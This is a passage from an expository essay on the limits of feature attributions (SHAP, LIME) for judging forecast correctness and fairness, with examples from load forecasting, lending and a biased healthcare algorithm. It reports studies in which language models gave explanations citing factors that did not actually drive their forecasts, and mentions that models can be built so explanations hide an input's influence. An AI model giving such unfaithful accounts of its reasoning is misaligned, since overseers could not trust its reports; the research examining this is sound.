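These were classification tasks, and a network may rely only on the edge of the pattern, so the caution about SHAPformer's generated series applies here too. The tester must also know what to look for, and finding a spurious signal that nobody suspects is harder.

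### The impossibility theorems

Even an exactly computed attribution can fail to answer basic questions about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for all methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the shares add up to the forecast minus the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

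The theorems concern what the model would do if one input changed. Suppose two load models use only temperature, and both forecast 32,000 MW on a 20°C day and average 30,000 MW over the year. Completeness then requires the explanation to give temperature a share of +2,000 MW in both. But around 20°C the first model's forecast rises with temperature, as it might where people use air conditioning, while the second model's falls. Their averages can still be equal because differences on much colder or hotter days can offset this one. A dispatcher who sees +2,000 MW therefore cannot tell whether a slightly warmer day would raise or lower the forecast. Two models that behave identically around 20°C can also have different averages, in which case temperature gets a different share in each.

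The main theorem makes this general. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near the case in question. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a right guess over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss has 0.5 of each and already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously, some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood, and the model could be any member of a rich family of functions. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition.

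This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (including one on credit approval) and three of them images. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to that input at all.

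The theorem does not apply in some cases. All the methods tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The gradient, the model's slope at the case in question, is reliable for small enough changes to the input. Gradients and LIME also did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, though no method did on the image datasets.

The surest way to learn how a model responds to a changed input is to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs can show whether a 5% change in ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. A dispatcher's question usually takes far fewer runs to answer. For example, running the load model at 19, 20 and 21°C shows which way the forecast moves.

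SHAP values mislead when readers use them to infer something they do not measure, but the theorems do not make the values themselves wrong. For example, a share of zero need not mean that the model ignores the input. Kechyn found that the promotion shares for a product almost always on promotion can add up to nearly zero, even though the model takes promotions into account.

### When explanations disagree

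Different methods often give different explanations of the same forecast. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that SHAP, LIME and gradient methods produce substantially different attributions for the same trained model, and that practitioners cannot reliably settle which to believe. (How clinicians react to such conflicts is a separate matter.)

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. In the linear model that adds 200 MW for each degree of cold, SHAP gives the temperature a share of zero on a day of exactly average temperature, while the gradient is still 200 MW per degree. Both are faithful to the model, because SHAP compares the day with the baseline and the gradient describes the effect of a small change from the day itself.

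Other disagreement comes from the method's instability. LIME alters copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations, as Haag and colleagues note. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* warns that LIME's explanation can also change drastically from one time step to the next while the model stays stable. An overseer who sees the explanation change from hour to hour could wrongly conclude that the model now relies on different inputs.

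Explanations can also differ because the underlying models differ. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared models trained on the same data from different random starting points. All performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. Each attribution may still be faithful to its own model. A hospital that retrains a risk score can therefore expect its explanations to change, even if its accuracy stays the same.

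Explanation methods can agree with each other without being faithful to the model, because they may share a baseline or an assumption. A developer can also build a model so that its explanation hides its dependence on an input. *Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator* notes this weakness in both SHAP and LIME.

### Reasons that language models give

A language model can explain its forecast, but the explanation is not guaranteed to match how the model arrived at it. Gong and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on share prices and road traffic. Each question combined a numerical history with a text about an event, such as an earnings surprise or a road accident. The model had to predict the response to the event, choosing from four categories for shares and three for traffic, and explain its choice.

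The researchers built 546 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differed only in the history (436 pairs) or only in the event (110 pairs), always in a way that should change the answer under rules based on research in finance and traffic flow. The models saw every question separately, so they could not tell that it belonged to a pair. Gong and colleagues then counted how often a model's explanations mentioned the factor that had changed, and how often both of its forecasts were right when they did. The ranges across the ten models were:

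| What changed | Explanations cited it | Both forecasts right, where cited |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price history | 11–55% | 4–30% |
| Financial event | 96–100% | 5–61% |
| Traffic history | 27–100% | 4–22% |
| Traffic incident | 37–100% | 7–64% |

The gap was widest for traffic history. Eight of the ten models cited it in more than 90% of pairs. One of them, GLM-5, cited it every time but got both forecasts right in only 4.4% of pairs, while random guessing among three categories would get both right 11% of the time. The questions were hard but answerable. On a matched sample of pairs with different share-price histories, three human annotators got both answers right 53% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the best model.

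The second column of percentages, however, measures more than faithfulness. If a model changes its forecast because of the factor it cites but chooses the wrong category, the pair still counts as unsupported. Low figures therefore mix unfaithful explanations with incorrect forecasts. The MiniMax-M3 example is clearer evidence because reversing the analyst's recommendation did not change the forecast. An overseer can run the same check on any reason a language model gives by changing the cited factor and asking for the forecast again.

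## Why a faithful explanation does not show that a forecast is correct

A test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, and a tester can run it before anyone knows how the forecast turned out. It is still tempting to treat a faithful and sensible explanation as evidence that the forecast is right. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. Software computes the attribution of a forecast from the model, its inputs and a baseline.
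2. Whether the forecast is correct depends on the outcome.
3. The same model can receive the same inputs on two occasions and meet different outcomes.

The same explanation can therefore accompany a right forecast or a wrong one, and nobody can tell which from the explanation alone.

The earlier forecast put tomorrow's peak at 36,000 MW, with shares of 3,500 MW for yesterday's load and 2,500 MW for the temperature. If demand reaches 36,200 MW, the forecast is off by 0.6%. If large industrial plants close overnight and the model's inputs don't include the closures, demand may reach only 31,000 MW, which would make the forecast 16% too high. The shares are the same in both cases, and equally faithful.

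Past outcomes influence an attribution indirectly, because the model learned from them. But a badly trained model also learned from past outcomes, and the shares attributed to its inputs add up just as exactly as a good model's.

A model receives only some of the information that affects demand, so the same inputs can be followed by different outcomes. Even if the inputs fully determined the outcome, as a date determines the day of the week, a model with a mistake in it would give wrong answers, and a faithful explanation would accurately describe the mistaken calculation.

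A model's correctness is judged over many cases, so one bad forecast does not make it incorrect. But even faithful explanations of many forecasts do not show that the model is correct. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. In an ordinary year, about 40 of them default, as forecast. In a recession, 90 might default even if all 1,000 had the same recorded incomes, debts and payment histories as in the ordinary year, and the bank would have the same 1,000 explanations.

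Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, similarly treats estimating trading losses, judging the estimate's reliability and deciding what to do about the risk as separate tasks. Suppose a model estimates that a bank's portfolio will lose more than $2 million on only one day in a hundred. An attribution that divides the $2 million among the portfolio's positions describes the estimate. To judge the estimate's reliability, the bank has to compare past estimates with the losses that followed.

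### From the phenomenon to the model to the explanation

Oh and Jin describe a chain with two links. A model *h* approximates a phenomenon *f*, such as the way weather and people's habits produce electricity demand, and an explanation *g* approximates the model:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Correctness concerns how well the model, *h*, matches what it is meant to predict, *f*, while faithfulness concerns how well the explanation, *g*, matches the model. A faithful explanation therefore describes what the model computes without showing that its forecast is correct. A record of accurate predictions, by contrast, gives people a reason to believe the next one.

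Oh and Jin criticize a more ambitious use of explanations. Scientists often explain a model to learn about the causes and mechanisms of the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin argue that the two verdicts, even combined, do not support claims about those causes and mechanisms, and that improving the verdicts does not help.

DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but the explanations highlighted image edges and the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the explanations were faithful in showing that the networks relied on the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. When tested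 at new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations did not show that lung tissue was a genuine sign of infection and the markers a spurious one. To tell the difference, the researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

A spurious clue can also hold in every case available for testing. Suppose sick patients always lie on the table in a different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will then make the same predictions for every available patient, so their validation records will be identical. Collecting more patients of the same sort would not distinguish the two networks. A researcher would need cases in which position no longer tracks disease, for example images edited to add the disease without changing the position, or scans from a ward that images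 everyone in the same position. Obtaining either requires knowledge of the disease or the ward that neither the validation record nor the explanation contains.

Oh and Jin's argument holds even for a model that is right about every possible input. One program might forecast demand by adding up heating, lighting and industrial use, while another looks up the same totals in an enormous table. Both predict perfectly, and each can be faithfully explained. Only the explanation of the adding program describes how demand arises, and one cannot tell which program one has from perfect accuracy and faithfulness. A developer can build known causes into a model from the start, but the knowledge of those causes then comes from the developer.

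Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for prediction. A person may be justified in believing that a model's output is approximately right "with no further account of why". A grid operator can act on forecasts from a model with a good record without knowing how the model works or what drives demand. But that record covers only the conditions in which the model was tested. For example, the network that detects the patient's position predicts very well until a hospital changes how it positions patients.

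### Whether an expert can judge the reasons

An experienced dispatcher has good reason to be suspicious if the forecast for a freezing day depends almost entirely on the day of the week. This is consistent with the three premises. They show that a plausible explanation does not prove a forecast correct, but bad forecasts could still come with odd explanations more often than good ones do. The usefulness of an odd explanation as a warning depends on how much more often this happens.

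Some invented figures illustrate the point. Suppose 10% of forecasts are bad, and that an expert finds the explanation plausible for 95% of good forecasts and 85% of bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a forecast with a plausible explanation is bad:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.085 / 0.940 ≈ 9%

Out of 1,000 forecasts, the numbers would be:

| Explanation | Good forecasts | Bad forecasts | Share that are bad |
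|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 855 | 85 | 9% |
| Implausible | 45 | 15 | 25% |

If 100 of 1,000 forecasts are bad, a plausible explanation lowers the estimated chance that a given forecast is bad only from 10% to 9%. An implausible explanation raises it to 25%, which is a reason to look more closely. But an expert who rejected every forecast with an implausible explanation would catch only 15 of the 100 bad forecasts and would also reject 45 good ones.

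The expert would do much better if only 20% of bad forecasts had plausible explanations, because then only about 2% of the forecasts with plausible explanations would be bad. Finding out whether experts can judge forecasts by their explanations therefore requires a record of which forecasts turned out to be bad.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) tested 16 explanation methods on networks that sorted brain tumours into lower and higher grades from scans, with about 88% accuracy. Each method produced heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a scan that mattered to the network. The researchers scored each heatmap for plausibility by how much of it fell inside the tumour, giving more weight to the more informative types of scan. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores for right and wrong predictions differed by more than chance would explain.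 But the two sets of scores overlapped so much that the researchers thought a doctor might not notice the difference.

Experts may not agree on what is plausible. Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons to rate heatmaps by how closely they matched their clinical judgement. Their agreement was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the 95% and 85% figures would differ from one expert to the next.

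A good model can also have an implausible explanation. The load model described earlier used a fan's heat to correct its thermometer reading, and an expert who saw the fan in the explanation might wrongly reject the model. Experts can also wrongly reject a model because it uses real patterns they do not yet know about, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out.

The best evidence for the dispatcher's reply comes from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which studied models that answer questions about pictures. People had marked the parts of each picture that mattered to the answer. Predictions were more accurate when the model's explanation agreed with these marks and was faithful to the model. When an explanation agreed with the marks but was not faithful, the advantage disappeared. Faithfulness therefore does matter to an expert who wants to judge a model by its reasoning,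 because an unfaithful explanation misdescribes that reasoning.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether a model that answers for the right reasons also does well on unfamiliar data. Their measures included whether the model still answered correctly when given only the important parts of a picture, and whether its confidence fell appropriately when given only the unimportant parts. These measures did not improve their predictions of a model's accuracy on data with a different mix of answers once they knew its accuracy on ordinary test data.

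Developers can also make explanations more plausible without making the model much better. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise clothing in pictures that also contained a misleading clue, such as a coloured square that usually appeared with one type of garment. Methods that rewarded the network when its explanation highlighted the garment raised the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on pictures where the clue no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

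The experiment used artificial pictures, so its figures do not apply to load or default models. But it shows that plausibility and accuracy can diverge when someone optimises for plausibility. A supplier who adjusts a model until reviewers like its explanations may have improved little else about the model.

Some features of an explanation help detect errors. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) tested whether the size of an explanation could separate right answers from wrong ones. Each explanation was a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer as long as the remaining pixels change only slightly. For both handwritten digits and traffic signs, the test used 500 images that a network had classified correctly and 500 that it had misclassified. Explanation size detected the errors about as well as the network's own confidence did. The researchers could show this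 only because they already knew which answers were wrong. A hospital or grid operator would likewise need past outcomes to learn whether explanation size is a useful warning for its own model and where to set the threshold.

### What an explanation can add to the inputs

There is also a mathematical limit on what an explanation can reveal about an outcome. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reasoner who knows how often each outcome follows each combination of inputs and forecast. Let *x* be the inputs, *ŷ* the forecast and *z* an explanation computed from the two. For any outcome *y*,

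P(*y* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*y* | *x*, *ŷ*)

Someone who has *x* and the forecast *ŷ* could compute the explanation *z* without help, so seeing *z* doesn't change any of their probabilities. Their best decision and its expected value therefore stay the same. If they have all the model's inputs, the forecast adds no information either.

An odd explanation can be a warning without containing any new information about the outcome. Suppose a broken thermometer reads −30°C on a mild day. The explanation will attribute a very large share of the load forecast to temperature, and a dispatcher who notices this may discover the fault. The false reading was already among the inputs, and the explanation only made it easier to spot. An explanation cannot reveal an overnight plant closure that was missing from the inputs.

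Guo and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are useless. Real people are not ideal reasoners. A nurse cannot weigh dozens of readings at once, and an explanation may draw attention to the two that matter. But under the theorem, a nurse with the explanation can do no better than an ideal reasoner who has only the underlying information.

Guo and colleagues estimated this ceiling for the decision whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scored 1 if it found disease and 0 if it did not, and no biopsy scored 0.5. Making ideal use of the patient's information raised the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike. An ideal reasoner who saw only an explanation gained substantially less, so most of the possible benefit lay in the patient's own data. This was true of SHAP, LIME and explanations that showed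 a similar patient, although the similar patients were more informative than the other two.

In some tasks an explanation can prove that an answer is correct. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a program that reports whether a maze has a way out. Finding a route may take a person a long time, but if the program draws one, the person can quickly trace it and confirm that it crosses no walls. Computer scientists call such an easily checked proof a certificate. A drawn route that runs into a wall, however, does not prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they allow this kind of checking, and that lists of important inputs usually do not allow it.

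Someone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but a dispatcher cannot check a demand forecast this way because tomorrow's demand does not exist yet. The dispatcher can check that the model used the right temperature forecast or included a public holiday, but no explanation makes it possible to trace those facts to the load that the meters will record.

Guo and colleagues think that Fok and Weld's condition is too strict, because an explanation that verifies nothing may still help people make better use of what they know. Their example is a general summary of a model's accuracy, which is the same for every case but can lead people to rely more on their own information when the model is unreliable. The example supports their point, but unlike an ordinary attribution, such a summary draws on past outcomes. Experiments with overseers are needed to determine whether explanations help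 in practice.

### Attributions that use outcomes

The argument so far concerns attributions of a forecast. Methods such as TempShap attribute the forecast's error instead, so the outcome is part of the calculation. Applying the formula for squared error to the 36,000 MW forecast gives different shares for the two possible outcomes:

| | Demand of 36,200 MW | Demand of 31,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the forecast: yesterday's load | +3,500 MW | +3,500 MW |
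| Share of the forecast: temperature | +2,500 MW | +2,500 MW |
| Reduction in squared error: yesterday's load | +22.9 million | −13.5 million |
| Reduction in squared error: temperature | +15.5 million | −10.5 million |

Both inputs improve the forecast over the plain average of 30,000 MW if demand reaches 36,200 MW, but worsen it if demand reaches only 31,000 MW. The error attribution distinguishes the good forecast from the bad one, but the simple error does too once the meters have recorded the demand.

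Error attributions are more useful for finding faults that an overall error figure hides. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an experiment in which the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of a hospital's records. The model's overall error did not reveal the change, but a plot over time showed the room 6 input clearly shifting from reducing the error to increasing it. Such a plot also revealed a temporary configuration problem at the hospital that nobody had noticed while cleaning the data.

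A developer can draw conclusions about tomorrow only by assuming that it will resemble the days already measured. If the temperature has reduced the error on hundreds of winter days, it will probably do so again on a similar winter day. The plant closure violates this assumption, as a recession does for a model that predicts defaults. Ordinary validation depends on the same assumption, and an error attribution in effect breaks down its results in more detail.

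### Understanding from simplified explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations cannot give real scientific understanding because they only approximate what the model does. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that this standard is too high. A completely accurate account of a complex network would be as hard to follow as the network, so any account that people can understand has to leave something out. Scientists accept this in other fields and learn a great deal from models that simplify the world. Oh sees no principled reason to accept interpretable models, which simplify a phenomenon, but reject post-hoc explanations, which simplify a model.

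Oh calls the acceptable kind of simplification "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation is true within limits that its users state openly. Oh also holds that understanding is "mediated", in that the explanation suggests an idea about the world, knowledge of the field helps people interpret it, and new evidence then tests it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had similarly argued that people can learn from a model without knowing its inner workings if enough evidence connects the model to the world.

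Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on stained sections of human pancreas. Researchers had long concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the team to look at fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The team measured the distances between islets and fat cells under the microscope and tested them with statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. The islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

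This is a real contribution, and it counts against judging models by plausibility alone. An expert who rejected any diabetes model that paid little attention to beta cells would have missed the finding. But the researchers established the finding by measuring the tissue, not by explaining the model, and Oh makes such empirical validation a condition of the whole defence.

The defence concerns models built for scientific discovery, and it assumes that the model already approximates the phenomenon well. A buyer of a load or default model needs to test that assumption. The defence also depends mainly on a single case study, as Oh acknowledges, and offers no measure of how much simplification is too much.

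Oh answers a second criticism, from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), who warned that explanations in health care can make people overconfident. Oh points out that human experts are prone to the same bias, and that their accounts of their own judgements are often rationalisations too. Giving up expert judgement for that reason would be absurd. The comparison is fair, but a hospital can judge a doctor by how earlier patients fared as well as by the doctor's explanations, and it can check a model's past forecasts in the same way.

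## Why an explanation does not show that a model is fair

A model with a good overall record can still do badly for some of the people it scores, and no explanation of a single forecast would reveal this. Finding such a pattern requires deciding what should be equal between groups and then comparing them.

### Equal error, equal calibration, equal need

One candidate is error. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, define a condition known as equalised odds:

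P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *A* = *a*′, *Y* = *y*)

Here *Y* is the actual outcome, *Ŷ* is the prediction, and *A* is a protected attribute such as race or sex. In lending, the condition means that among applicants who would repay, the bank refuses the same fraction of every group.

Another candidate is calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, write it for a score *R* and a group *G* as

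P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r*

Among people given a score of 20%, about 20% must be ill within each group, not just overall. A model that gave everybody their group's average risk would pass this test, but it wouldn't help a nurse identify who in the group is ill. Petersen and colleagues therefore also want the score to rank people by risk about equally well in each group.

When a forecast decides who gets help, people with equal need should also have an equal chance of getting it. Neither formula can guarantee this if the outcome *Y* is a poor measure of need.

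These conditions can conflict. Suppose a bank's model gives every borrower a default risk of either 10% or 40%, both figures are right in both groups, and the bank refuses everyone at 40%. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the result might be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 10%, accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Scored 40%, refused | 200 | 600 |
| Would repay | 840 | 720 |
| Would repay but refused | 120 (14%) | 360 (50%) |

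The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the bank refuses creditworthy people 3.5 times as often if they are from group B. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that calibration and equalised odds cannot both hold, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups with the same rate of default. Petersen and colleagues add that the conflict arises when both conditions apply to the score itself, so a calibrated score can still lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. Somebody has to choose which condition matters for the decision, and an attribution does not help them choose.

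### A model that never sees the group

Developers often offer the simpler assurance that the model does not use the protected attribute. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness". This assurance does not settle questions of error, calibration or need, because it describes the model's inputs and those questions concern what happens to people in each group.

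Suppose two groups are the same size and everyone in them has a medical need of 100 units. Treating a member of group A costs 100 a year. Treating a member of group B costs only 80, because people in that group find it harder to see a doctor. A model predicts next year's cost from this year's and is always exactly right. A care programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above 90, so it admits all of group A and nobody from group B.

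The average forecast is 90, so the attribution assigns this year's cost +10 for each member of group A and −10 for each member of group B. Group membership gets zero because it is not an input. The explanation is faithful, and both the error in predicting cost and the calibration error are zero in each group. Only a comparison with need shows that the programme has excluded half of the people who need it.

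Suppose instead that members of group B cost less because they are healthier, with a need of 80. The costs, forecasts and attributions are the same as before, but the programme now admits the people with greater need. A reviewer therefore cannot use the explanation to tell the two situations apart.

Conditional Shapley values, which can give a share to a variable the model never uses, would not solve the problem. If an analyst added group membership to the list, membership would get half of the 10 units, because it determines cost in this example. But it would get the same share if group B were healthier.

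### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this flaw in a widely used commercial algorithm. American health systems use it to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Outside researchers can seldom see how such a product works, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

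The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but deliberately excluded race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

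Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm's scores were roughly fair to Black and White patients as forecasts of cost, but not as a guide to health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

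The model used cost as a biased proxy for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Even an accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

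To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the White and Black patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the outcome to predict. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model, the results were:

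| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome being predicted nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. None of the three models used race, so an attribution restricted to their inputs would have assigned race no contribution.

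Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the ones with the worst predicted health.

### What followed

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction was measured in a trial, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe putting the improvement into a later version of the product only as a goal.

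PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a part of UnitedHealth Group. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide the choice of patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures partly undermine that defence, since doctors' decisions had changed the outcome so little. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) reported that New York State officials asked UnitedHealth to investigate and to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory. In 2020, another supplier, Milliman, used similar measures to test for racial bias in its own risk models, which do not use past costs.

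Leaving out past costs can help even when cost is the only outcome a developer can train a model to predict. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, and another from 128 that excluded past costs, race, sex and age. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Because they removed these inputs together, the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

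They also prove when a developer should drop an input. Suppose a model predicts a proxy for the true outcome, and its forecast is linear in the input. If, given the other inputs, that input is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, then dropping it improves predictions of the true outcome. Their example is policing. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will predict a higher risk for that person because of the area, and a faithful attribution will give the area a positive share. That share does not reveal that the area predicts less offending among people with the same arrest record.

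### Loans

In lending, removing race from the inputs does not remove information about race. Loftus and colleagues note that a person's address often predicts race fairly accurately. If a bank's model uses the address but not race, marginal Shapley values will assign importance to the address and none to race. The bank could drop the address too, but income and employment history also reflect how employers and others have treated different groups. Kusner and Loftus describe a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

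Accurate reasons for each refusal do not show that refusals are even-handed. In the bank example, suppose a recent missed payment raises a borrower's risk from 10% to 40%. All 800 refused applicants could then receive a notice giving the same true reason. Yet the bank would have refused half of the creditworthy applicants in group B and only a seventh of those in group A. An auditor could read all 800 notices without finding this out, because they record neither the applicant's group nor whether the applicant would have repaid.

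To compare error rates properly, the bank would have to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, or grant some loans it would normally refuse.

Even equal error rates might not satisfy everyone. Kusner and Loftus describe a lender that accepts equal percentages of the disabled and non-disabled applicants who would repay. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the lender's equal percentages will not correct that disadvantage.

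### Electricity

Much less is known about who is harmed by poor energy forecasts. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues found little research on the harms of forecasting in general. They suggest this is partly because most forecasts concern totals rather than individuals, organisations keep forecasts private, and people have little reason to complain when many are affected but each person is harmed only slightly.

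Local errors can cancel out in a regional total. If a forecast is 100 MW too low in one district and 100 MW too high in another, the regional error is zero, and an attribution of the regional forecast would look the same as if both districts had been forecast perfectly. Checking whether forecasts are worse for poorer districts, for example, would require meter readings and forecasts for each district. Identifying whom the errors harm would also require a study of tariffs and outages.

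### When using the group makes a model fairer

A nonzero share for a protected attribute does not prove that a model is unfair either. Suppose a blood test result goes with a 20% risk of deterioration in one group of patients and a 40% risk in another group of the same size. A model that doesn't know the group will estimate a 30% risk for everyone with that result, which is ten points too high for the first group and ten too low for the second. If the alert threshold is 35%, the alert will miss every patient in the second group with that result.

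A model that uses group membership can give the correct predictions of 20% and 40%, and its alert will reach the second group. Among patients with this result, its attribution to group membership is −10 points for the first group and +10 for the second, compared with zero for the model that ignores group membership. A hospital that treated zero attribution as a sign of fairness would choose the model with unequal errors.

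The example assumes that hospitals record deterioration equally well in both groups. There is good reason to be wary of such assumptions in medicine. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 review by Vyas and colleagues that documented at least thirteen clinical algorithms whose corrections for race had harmed patients. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race and ethnicity in lung tests, to address the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions doing the same. Whether a model is fairer with or without the attribute depends on its errors in each group, which a hospital can measure only with outcome data it trusts.

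### Explaining the disparity itself

A defender of attributions could reply that they should explain the difference between groups instead of a single forecast. This is possible. Each person's shares add up to their forecast minus a common baseline, so the shares also divide up the gap between the groups' average forecasts:

average forecast in B − average forecast in A = Σ [ average φ(*i*) in B − average φ(*i*) in A ]

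The sum is over the inputs. In the bank example, the average forecast is 16% in group A and 28% in group B, and missed payments account for the whole 12-point gap. A developer who wants to reduce the gap therefore knows to examine that input.

The calculation requires each person's group membership, which a bank may no longer be able to determine if it has deleted the attribute from its records. It also doesn't show whether the gap is justified. In the example, the gap is an accurate forecast because 28% of group B would default. If only 20% would, the calculation would give the same shares, but the model would be overstating the group's risk by eight points.

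An analyst with outcomes can go further and attribute the error in each group, with the squared-error formula that TempShap uses. But the answer depends on which outcome the analyst chooses. In the care programme, where this year's cost is the only input, it gets these shares:

| Quantity attributed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | +10 | −10 |
| Reduction in squared error, measured against cost | +100 | +100 |
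| Reduction in squared error, measured against need | +100 | −300 |

The input helps both groups equally when the forecasts are measured against cost, so the analyst would find no disparity to explain. But it makes the forecasts for group B much worse than the plain average of 90 when they are measured against a need of 100. Only the last row shows this disparity, and the analyst must already have data on need by group to compute it. Those data would reveal the disparity without any attribution, though the attribution can help the analyst trace its source when a model has many inputs.

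To trace a disparity to its causes, Kusner and Loftus recommend causal models, which describe how group membership affects each input and the outcome. They warn that many causal models can fit the same data, so an analyst needs experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

### Testing groups directly

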